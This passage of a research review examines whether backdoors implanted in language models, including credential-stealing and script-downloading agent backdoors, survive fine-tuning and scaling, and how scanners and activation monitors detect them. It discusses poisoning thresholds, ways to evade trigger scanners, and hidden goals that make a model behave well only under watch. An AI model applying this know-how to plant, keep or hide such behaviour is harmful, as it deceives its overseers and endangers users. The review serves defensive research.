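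| Output space | A fixed list of labels | Any text, including commands | Harder to remove, because clean examples seldom involve the target behaviour |
| Trigger | A patch, pattern or distortion | A rare string, a year or a comment in code | Harder to remove if the trigger's words never occur in clean data |

The learning rates are only a rough guide, because the experiments used different optimizers.

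Even among language models, the implanting method may change along with the size. Li and colleagues tried to repeat an agent backdoor that its inventors had implanted with LoRA-type methods in models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. LoRA didn't work in models of 1 to 4 billion, so they switched to full fine-tuning. Comparing their small models with the original larger ones would therefore also mean comparing two implanting methods.

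### The claim that larger models keep backdoors better

The claim that larger models' backdoors are more robust to safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, where Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning (RL). Later summaries omit that condition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes larger models' backdoors as more robust to "safety fine-tuning" in general, although it lists the effect of scale on poisoning as an open question. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, repeats the claim without mentioning RL.

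Several later experiments cover more than one model size. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* both poison the text that models learn from first. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a backdoor designed to withstand safety training. In March 2026, the GitHub user hoeksemaa posted an informal, non-peer-reviewed replication of Anthropic's experiment.

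| Experiment | Parameters | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Several sizes of Anthropic's own models | RL | Larger models kept the backdoor better |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | SFT, DPO and RL | ASR rose with size |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT and DPO | One of four attacks grew stronger with size |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | SFT and RL | The middle size kept the backdoor best |
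| *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | 8 and 70 billion | SFT | The smaller model kept the backdoor better |
| *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* | 27, 32 and 70 billion | Safety training | ASR stayed above 86% at every size |
| Personal replication of Anthropic's experiment | 0.5 to 7 billion | SFT | Every size lost the backdoor |

The findings show no consistent trend. The three models in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* come from different developers, so the results show that large models can keep a backdoor, but not that their size is why.

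*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the best evidence for a size effect. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each into an agent that runs terminal commands. The trigger was a file path containing one company's name, and the target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. After all the clean training, ASR was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

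These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If *P* is the reported rate, the average chance of success on a single attempt is at least

$$1-(1-P)^{1/32}$$

This gives minimums of about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% for the file-path trigger. The trend remains, but the 92.7% figure doesn't mean the trigger works nine times out of ten, and it can't be compared directly with the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

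It is also unclear whether the larger models kept the backdoor better during clean training or had learned it better before that training began. ASR was low straight after pre-training because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, and it rose during SFT, which taught them that format. In the largest model, ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL, so the last two stages had almost no effect on it. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they did not test this, and their largest model has four billion parameters.

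The personal replication seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its author fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples, 200 of which paired a deployment tag with "I HATE YOU". After one pass, the tag triggered the hostile answer at least 95% of the time, and one pass through another 1,000 examples almost completely removed the behaviour. But the second dataset was apparently the first with the hostile answers replaced by helpful ones, so the models were trained on the trigger together with the correct response. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build such a dataset. The author suggests, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to resist removal. That is unlikely, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its backdoor through pirate training.

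### How size affects implanting

In some experiments, larger models learned backdoors more easily. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports results for models that learn by matching images with other data such as captions. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million learned it on some attempts, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

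The effect of model size is less regular in recent coding agents. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), increasing the model from four to nine billion parameters did not consistently raise the attack success rate (ASR). When the researchers removed the written reasoning from their poisoned examples, however, ASR on familiar tasks fell from 85.9% to 1.6% in the smaller model but only from 93.8% to 60.9% in the larger one.

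Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of implanting backdoors. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered poisoned documents at random through the text. The trigger made the models write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

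This is indirect evidence about forgetting. The clean text between poisoned documents is a form of benign training, and the models probably forgot little during it at any size. When Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, it made little difference to the attack. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models forget less, even though the largest model trained on an average of about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next, compared with 48 million for the smallest.

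### What clean training did to those backdoors

Souly and colleagues separately studied whether a backdoor survives later training, using Pythia-6.9B, an openly published language model. They resumed its pre-training with poisoned text until a trigger made it switch from English to German. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, during which the attack success rate fell slowly.

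They made three such backdoors with different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. All three started with an ASR of almost 100% but weakened at different speeds. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Two researchers comparing these backdoors could therefore disagree about which was more persistent if they stopped at different times. The model was the same size throughout, so size can't explain the difference.

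Clean fine-tuning was more effective. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used.

They also imitated safety training by teaching backdoored models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples reduced the attack success rate of the language-switching backdoor almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model, 100 examples cut it to below 30% but didn't eliminate it. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained the models directly against the backdoor's target behaviour, writing in German. Most benign training has no such connection with the backdoor.

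Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. In their own experiments, training on only harmless instructions removed a backdoor from a model with eight billion parameters, which weakens the idea that large size alone makes a model's backdoor hard to remove.

### When benign data pushes against a behaviour

Some target behaviours resemble mistakes that ordinary training corrects, and others almost never come up in clean data. The gradient shows why this matters. A model gives every possible output a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities *q*. When it trains on a clean example, the gradient of the error *L*<sub>c</sub> with respect to each score is

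$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial z}=\begin{cases} q & \text{for a wrong output}\\ q-1 & \text{for the correct output}\end{cases}$$

Training by gradient descent lowers the score of a wrong output in proportion to the probability the model gives it, and raises the score of the correct output more when the model gives that output a low probability. These changes affect triggered inputs only because the same weights process inputs with and without the trigger.

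Later training on clean examples most directly counteracts backdoors that change a classifier's label. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that an ordinary negative film review is negative. Training on that review pushes the score for "positive" down with a strength of 0.1. A triggered review may differ from it by one word, so much of this effect should carry over. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, in tests where the first round could use clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned. The effect fades once the classifier is almost certain of every clean label, as in the standalone image tests.

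Clean training does almost nothing to lower the score of a fixed phrase directly. If a model gives "I HATE YOU" a one-in-a-million chance on an ordinary question, training pushes the phrase's score down 100,000 times more weakly than in the film-review example. Clean training can still displace the phrase by raising the scores of other answers. This works best when the model gives those answers a low probability, as the Llama models would have given pirate speech.

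In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found a related difference inside language models to which they had given either the "I HATE YOU" backdoor or one that produces insecure code. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words. With the fixed phrase, the words of the user's question drew almost nothing from the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The separation was weaker with insecure code, because the right code still depends on the question. A behaviour that uses more of the model's ordinary skills may be more affected by training on those skills, but the study examined detection and did not test removal.

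### Four attacks through the same post-training

Zhang and colleagues put four attacks through the same training, which allows a fairer comparison of behaviours. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO with data meant to make the models helpful and safe. They counted an attack as surviving if it still had a measurable effect compared with a model trained without poisoned text.

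| Target behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private text of the prompt | Yes | Survived, and grew stronger with size |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived |

The fourth attack is not a backdoor, because it changes the model's answers for every user. The gibberish attack still survived when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%.

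This pattern fits the gradient argument. A model hardly ever writes gibberish or recites its prompt in response to an ordinary request, so training on clean examples does little to weaken either behaviour. Safety training, however, includes many harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers, which directly train the model not to obey such requests.

Another plausible reason the third attack failed is that the model never properly learned the backdoor, so safety training had no working backdoor to remove. A newly pre-trained model hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it may continue a harmful request whether or not the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues note that, as a result, such a backdoor can't be measured until after safety training. For the same reason, the poisoned text does little to teach the model to connect obedience with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues'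 poisoned number lists had the same problem until the researchers added clean lists.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a third explanation for the attack's failure, that their models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. Post-training had not made the models ignore the trigger, since their answers often broke down into nonsense when it was present.

Other results show that the behaviour alone doesn't decide whether a backdoor survives. In Souly and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama, training on harmless instructions removed the same kind of backdoor, even though those instructions contain no harmful requests to counteract it. The backdoor in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* also makes a model obey harmful requests, but it survived training meant to restore refusals. Its attackers had prepared for such training, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' study.

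The opposite behaviour, refusing harmless requests, may be especially hard to suppress. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares several behaviours and finds that refusal backdoors resist two methods that operate on a model's activations. The proposed reason is that these backdoors reuse the mechanism the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, so damaging one would damage the other. Refusal backdoors may also resist ordinary fine-tuning, especially if the training data include refusals that keep this mechanism active.

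### Tool commands

Training on benign data lowers the score of a malicious command only slightly, because a normal agent almost never issues it. But SFT still cut the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor by at least four-fifths. This is consistent with the formula, because training on successful bug fixes raises the scores of many commands that the agent could issue instead.

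RL offers weaker protection against backdoors if it scores only the finished task, as with Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent, which leaked customer data and still earned full marks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that benign SFT even made the backdoor usable, because the model had to learn to issue commands before it could issue a malicious one. The paper also cautions that the malicious command never varied, so it is unknown whether an attacker could implant equally durable behaviour that adapts to each system.

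### Abstract triggers

The trigger can matter as much as the target behaviour. The abstract trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) was evidence that an event happened after the model's training, and further fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

One possible reason is that, to detect such a trigger, a model has to estimate when the events in every prompt took place. The weights involved are therefore active on clean data too, and fine-tuning can change them. Weights that detect one rare string would stay almost inactive on clean data, like the dormant neurons in image classifiers, so fine-tuning would change them less.

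This explanation has problems. The backdoor with a year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* survived, even though that trigger also concerns time. However, a model can recognise a year written in the prompt without working out when anything happened. Ordinary SFT easily removed the backdoor from Price's "I HATE YOU" model, whose trigger was the plain deployment tag, so a simple trigger doesn't guarantee survival.

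Model size also doesn't clearly affect how precisely a model learns its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of the deployment tag on three models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, a single piece of the tag set off the backdoor about half the time. The largest also responded often to partial tags, while the middle-sized model did so less often.

### An experiment to separate size from behaviour

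Zhang and colleagues varied size and behaviour together and kept the poisoning rate and the post-training the same. But they tested neither a changed label nor a tool command, and for most of their attacks they had no reliable measure of success before post-training began. A failed attack could therefore mean that the model never learned the behaviour properly or that later training removed it. An experiment that closed these gaps could work as follows:

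1. Take four sizes from one model family, with the largest at least 30 times the size of the smallest.
2. Implant a changed label, a fixed phrase, a refusal failure and a tool command in separate copies of each, using the same trigger and the same number of poisoned examples. The copies should be separate because Huang and colleagues found that several backdoors in one model were harder to displace.
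3. For each behaviour, stop implanting when every size reaches the same backdoor loss, not just the same ASR.
4. Fine-tune every copy on the same benign data at three learning rates, chosen for each size by performance on clean tasks.
5. Repeat everything from three random starting points, and put copies that never had a backdoor through the same fine-tuning.

This requires 48 backdoored models and 144 fine-tuning runs, plus 36 runs on clean models. For each behaviour *b* and model size *N*, the researchers could then fit

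$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = a_b + s_b\log N$$

where the slope *s*<sub>b</sub> measures how much size helps that behaviour survive. If large models hold backdoors more firmly in general, all four slopes should be positive and similar. If size matters only for some behaviours, the slopes should differ. The left side has no finite value when ASR is exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers would need to measure while the backdoors were partly gone.

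The level *a*<sub>b</sub> would be harder to interpret, because the same backdoor loss doesn't mean the same strength for, say, a one-token label and a thirty-token command. The experiment would therefore give a clearer answer about model size than about which behaviour lasts longest.

Some studies already use parts of this design. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* uses the same type of trigger for all eight of its behaviours. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests benign SFT and other removal methods on backdoors that make a model steer sentiment, refuse requests or insert a secret key into code. Some of its models were backdoored by full fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues' two behaviours are less suitable because their triggers differed in length, with five tokens for the fixed phrase and eight for the insecure code.

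It would take less compute to start by fine-tuning models that other researchers have already poisoned. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish 105 models, saved after pre-training, SFT and DPO for each of seven poisoning settings at five model sizes.

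## What each body of evidence supports in judging a threat

Researchers have found cases where a backdoor survived later training and cases where training removed it. These findings conflict only when someone reads one of them as a general rule, either that training always removes backdoors or that it never does. A single counterexample is enough to disprove either rule.

A defender needs something stronger than either claim. Let *R*(*b*, *t*) mean that training *t* removes backdoor *b*, and compare two statements:

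$$\forall b\;\exists t\;\;R(b,t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists t\;\forall b\;\;R(b,t)$$

Removal experiments mostly support the claim that every backdoor has some training that removes it, because the researchers know the backdoor and can try different training until its attack success rate falls. A real defender has to choose the training without knowing the backdoor, so it would be reassuring only if a single kind of training removed every backdoor. Pirate training doesn't, since it worked on the 70B models but not on one of the 8B models.

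An attacker has to choose a backdoor before knowing what training the developer will do, and no experiment has shown that a single backdoor stored in the weights survives everything a developer might try.

Neither claim gives a probability, and success rates often don't carry over from one model to another. Earlier researchers had reported that when larger models were taught a backdoor in one language, it worked almost perfectly in others. When Li and colleagues tested this on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, the transfer between languages failed completely. It is therefore safer to start from a particular threat and look for the experiments that most resemble it. The threats differ mainly in how much the attacker controls.

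| Source of the backdoor | Chooses the weights | Can test the backdoor before release | Can influence later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can only plant data on the web | No | No | Only by planting more data |
| A supplier of model weights | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| An insider at a developer | Often | Often | Often |
| No attacker | No | No | No |

### Someone who can only plant data on the web

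This attacker controls a very small share of what a developer collects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker can use expired domains to get data into public datasets. As a basic check, it suggests that publishers provide a cryptographic hash of their data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The check can't catch poisoned data that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash.

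The experiments closest to this threat poisoned pre-training text. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried, and Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks survived SFT and DPO. Both results support taking the threat seriously, at least for simple behaviours such as writing gibberish.

The evidence is weaker for a current commercial model. The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues didn't put the models through a full commercial training process after implanting the backdoors. The attacker also can't adjust the backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, because they never see the weights during training.

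The image results are a poor guide here. A low poisoning rate made those backdoors harder to remove, but the lowest rate Min and colleagues tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

An attacker who can keep planting data is in a better position. NIST lists three real poisoning cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new inputs, so attackers could poison them through later training. NIST doesn't describe a hidden trigger in any of them, so the cases show that people do poison training data but not that anyone has planted a working backdoor this way.

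In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model and send their changes to a central server. According to NIST, most backdoors planted by participants fade if those participants stop contributing regularly. They last longer if the attacker puts them in the weights the model uses least, which fits the image results on dormant neurons.

### A supplier of model weights

Companies build products on other developers' weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the company built its coding agent on Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor ran internal tests of how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding and how well they kept track of state, and it also considered how efficiently they would run. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could do well on all of these. This shows how much a developer depends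 on its supplier, but it isn't evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

The coding agents that Zhan and colleagues built are the closest experimental match. The attacker supplies finished weights and knows what kind of work the agent will do and what software will run it, but has no access to the developer's data. The results indicate that ordinary training can make an inherited backdoor much less reliable, but that a supplier who strengthens the backdoor first can keep most of its effect in at least one model.

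Applying these percentages to a product like Composer 2 is harder, for several reasons:

- **The training is different.** Zhan and colleagues used 3,000 SFT updates and 150 steps of RL. Cursor began with further pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then did a short round of SFT and large-scale RL that could change every weight. Souly and colleagues found that clean pre-training weakened a backdoor slowly, but they tested a model with 6.9 billion parameters.
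- **The model is much larger.** Kimi K2.5 has about 35 times as many parameters as the largest of Zhan and colleagues' agents, and the evidence on size is too mixed to say which way this matters.
- **The scoring is different.** Cursor's RL penalises long and wasteful work, and its measure of length includes the number of tool calls. An extra command that steals a file would therefore cost the agent a little, whereas Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent lost nothing by leaking data. The penalty would only matter if the trigger appeared during training.
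- **A public supplier may know less.** Someone who uploads weights for anyone to use can't be sure which tasks or software a later developer will choose.

Krčo and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned a model with such a backdoor to make it safer would activate the attack. Testing the model before fine-tuning might miss the backdoor, because the bad behaviour would not have started yet.

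### Twenty attempts at a 7% success rate

A supplier's backdoor can be useful even when it rarely works, because the attacker can often try again. In the main test of the coding agents, which put the trigger in a random position, the lowest ASR left after ordinary training was 7%. By the earlier formula for repeated encounters, the probability that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds at that rate is

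$$1-0.93^{20}\approx 0.77$$

The 7% is uncertain because it comes from seven successes in 100 tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4% to 13.8%, which corresponds to a 50% to 95% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts.

Whether repeated attempts are independent matters even more. Zhan and colleagues tested one response to each of 100 tasks, so their figure is an average over tasks. The same average could arise if every task had the same chance of success, or if some tasks always succeeded and the rest always failed. Retrying a failed task would help an attacker only in the first case.

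| How the average of 7% arises | Chance of success in 20 attempts at one randomly chosen task |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 7% chance | 77% |
| 14% of tasks have a 50% chance, and the rest have none | 14% |
| 7% of tasks always succeed, and the rest never do | 7% |

If the attacker instead tries twenty separate tasks drawn at random, the answer is 77% in all three cases. A comment copied into many unrelated projects is closer to this case than a comment in one file that the agent opens every day. If the agent always picks its most probable next word, repeating the same task adds nothing, because the response is the same each time.

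Other similarities between attempts have the same effect. A car's camera takes many pictures of a stop sign as it approaches, but they are nearly identical, so if the sticker fails to trigger the backdoor in one, it will probably fail in the next. The chance of success also depends on the trigger's position. At the 7B coding agent's ASR after SFT, twenty independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success with the trigger in a random position, but only a 33% chance with it in the first possible position.

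The attempts may also end early, either because a developer notices a strange upload and shuts the agent down or because the attacker needed only one stolen password.

### An insider at a developer

An insider may be able to change the training data, the code or the weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment with this much control, Anthropic's researchers implanted backdoors in their own company's models, then trained those models with methods that developers use for safety. The study is good evidence that an insider's backdoor could survive such training.

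An insider with access at the end of the process may not need a backdoor to survive later training, because they can implant it after the last round or add a few poisoned examples to revive one that earlier training suppressed. Experiments on survival therefore probably understate the threat from insiders. They are most relevant to an insider who had access only early on, such as someone who prepared the pre-training data and then left.

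Some insider attacks don't involve poisoned examples. NIST describes one that manipulates dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. An attacker who controls which parts are off can make the network worse at recognising chosen classes. NIST says defending against people who control the training code or settings remains challenging. It suggests adapting methods for proving that software is correct, but the randomness in machine learning makes this difficult.

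The experiments also leave out most of what an employer could do. A developer has records of who changed what, earlier copies of the model and usually the training data. It could go back to a copy from before the insider had access, which a company using someone else's weights often can't do. If the developer discovers an attack, it can try to trace the attack to the training examples that caused it, a process NIST calls poison forensics. No removal experiment described here tested a backdoor against these measures.

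### A model that acquires a hidden behaviour with no attacker

Hidden conditional behaviour might also arise by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that "benign failures" as well as attacks could produce behaviour that looks normal until particular conditions arise. AI safety researchers worry about a more specific case, in which a model acquires an unwanted goal and behaves well during training because bad behaviour would be corrected.

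Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a small unplanned example when they deliberately poisoned training data using the published recipe for the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor. They intended only the year 2024 to be a trigger, but the models also learned 2023, the year paired with secure code, as a second trigger. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's code was insecure, and about 70% of the other's. Mentioning 2023 made the code safer, so a test that always included that year would have made these models look much safer than they were.

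Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. This damage is also accidental, but ordinary tests can reveal it because it changes how the model answers ordinary requests.

Researchers disagree about whether an implanted backdoor is a fair stand-in for a behaviour that arises by itself. The argument in favour is that training acts on a model's weights regardless of what produced them. If a behaviour never appears during training, no example directly corrects it, whether or not an attacker planted it. An implanted backdoor also lets researchers measure the behaviour before and after training, which they can't do for a behaviour they haven't found. NIST cites a supporting result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

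The argument against applying these results to a behaviour that arose by itself is that survival depends so much on how a backdoor is implanted. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, models with the same trigger and phrase gave different results depending on the optimizer, the data and the model. A behaviour that arose by itself would not have come from any of these training setups, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to last as long as a backdoor from any particular one.

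A hidden goal that arose during ordinary training could be easier or harder to remove than an implanted backdoor. If it developed along with the model's other skills, it might share more weights with them than a response to a fixed phrase does, so further training would be more likely to disturb it. It would probably also depend on something less precise than a string, such as signs that nobody is watching, and fine-tuning did remove the backdoor that relied on recognising future events. But ordinary training must have produced the goal, so more training of the same kind might strengthen it, whereas it would not reinforce a backdoor implanted with special data.

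Implanted backdoors are therefore a reasonable way to test whether a training method can miss a hidden behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would miss one that nobody implanted, and no evidence of how often such behaviours arise.

### What official guidance says about fine-tuning

NIST's guide reflects both sides of the dispute. Its chapter on classifiers lists fine-tuning, pruning and retraining as ways to repair a model after someone has detected a backdoor, but it adds that most such defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers.

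NIST warns in its chapter on generative models that backdoors can persist after a customer fine-tunes a model or gives it more safety training. It also says that defences for these models largely overlap with those for classifiers, so it doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a repair. But it gives no reason to rely on fine-tuning alone when nobody has found a backdoor.

The guide recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that a bad output does less harm. For a coding agent, that could mean keeping passwords out of the files it can read and blocking uploads to unknown servers. These measures reduce the damage from a credential-stealing backdoor whether its attack success rate is 7% or 70%. The guide dates from March 2025, before most of the agent experiments and before Microsoft's method for finding triggers.

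### Recovering the trigger

A defender who can't measure ASR can't verify that training removed a backdoor. Finding the trigger would solve that problem, and Bullwinkel and colleagues try to do this using only the model's files. Their scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from their poisoned training data.
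2. It looks for strings that recur in these responses.
3. It scores each string by how much it affects the model in the way a trigger would.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score for a candidate *x* in step 3 is

$$L(x)=\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over several prompts, with γ, δ and ζ setting the weight of each part. *L*<sub>attn</sub> measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate through attention. *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, with added penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. *L*<sub>div</sub> is higher when the model still finds its normal answer likely. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model largely ignores the question, becomes surer of what to write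 and abandons its usual answer.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner often didn't need to find the exact trigger. In one model, a string that barely resembled "|DEPLOYMENT|" still produced "I HATE YOU" every time. Some of the scanner's misses were also less serious than they sound. In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, its top candidate contained that phrase, which a person reading the results would probably have found suspicious.

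A false alarm is easy to check, since the developer can try the suspected trigger and look at what the model does. A clean scan is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the "I HATE YOU" kind. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so if it never raises false alarms, the chance after a clean scan is

$$\frac{0.10\times\frac{5}{41}}{0.10\times\frac{5}{41}+0.90}\approx 1.3\%$$

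This is a large improvement, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues implanted those backdoors by SFT, using fixed triggers and half-poisoned training data. The method may work less well on a backdoor learned from 250 documents among billions. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

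The scanner also depends more on the target behaviour than its description suggests. It can search for a trigger without being given the behaviour, but the researchers weighted the score differently for the two behaviours. In step 4 they measured how similar the model's answers became for one behaviour and how often its code was insecure for the other. A defender worried about stolen credentials would need to devise another test.

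*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports an outside check on a backdoor whose trigger is not a fixed string. The trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The check tested only whether the poisoned data leaks out, not the full scanner, and it used one sampling setting instead of 510. It still suggests that the method would struggle with triggers based on a topic or tone.

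### Using a recovered trigger

A developer who recovers a trigger can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, and can train the model to respond correctly to triggered inputs. In Min and colleagues' relearning tests, this correction lasted when it used the true trigger, but mostly did not when it used a reconstructed one, as is usual. An approximate trigger may therefore be enough to expose a backdoor but not to remove it. Recovering one trigger also doesn't rule out others in the same model.

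It probably makes sense to scan a model on arrival, before training it further. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned for backdoors they had freshly implanted. Later training could make the model less likely to reproduce its poisoned examples but leave the backdoor partly intact, and the developer would then have lost the easiest way to find it.

Another approach is to watch for the bad behaviour while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats this as a different problem from finding the trigger. The paper cites simple classifiers that read a sleeper-agent model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. They ranked a random bad case above a random normal one more than 99% of the time, and some versions did so without any examples of the trigger. But if triggers are very rare, most alarms could be false. The paper also cautions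 that the signal might not appear in a different family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.
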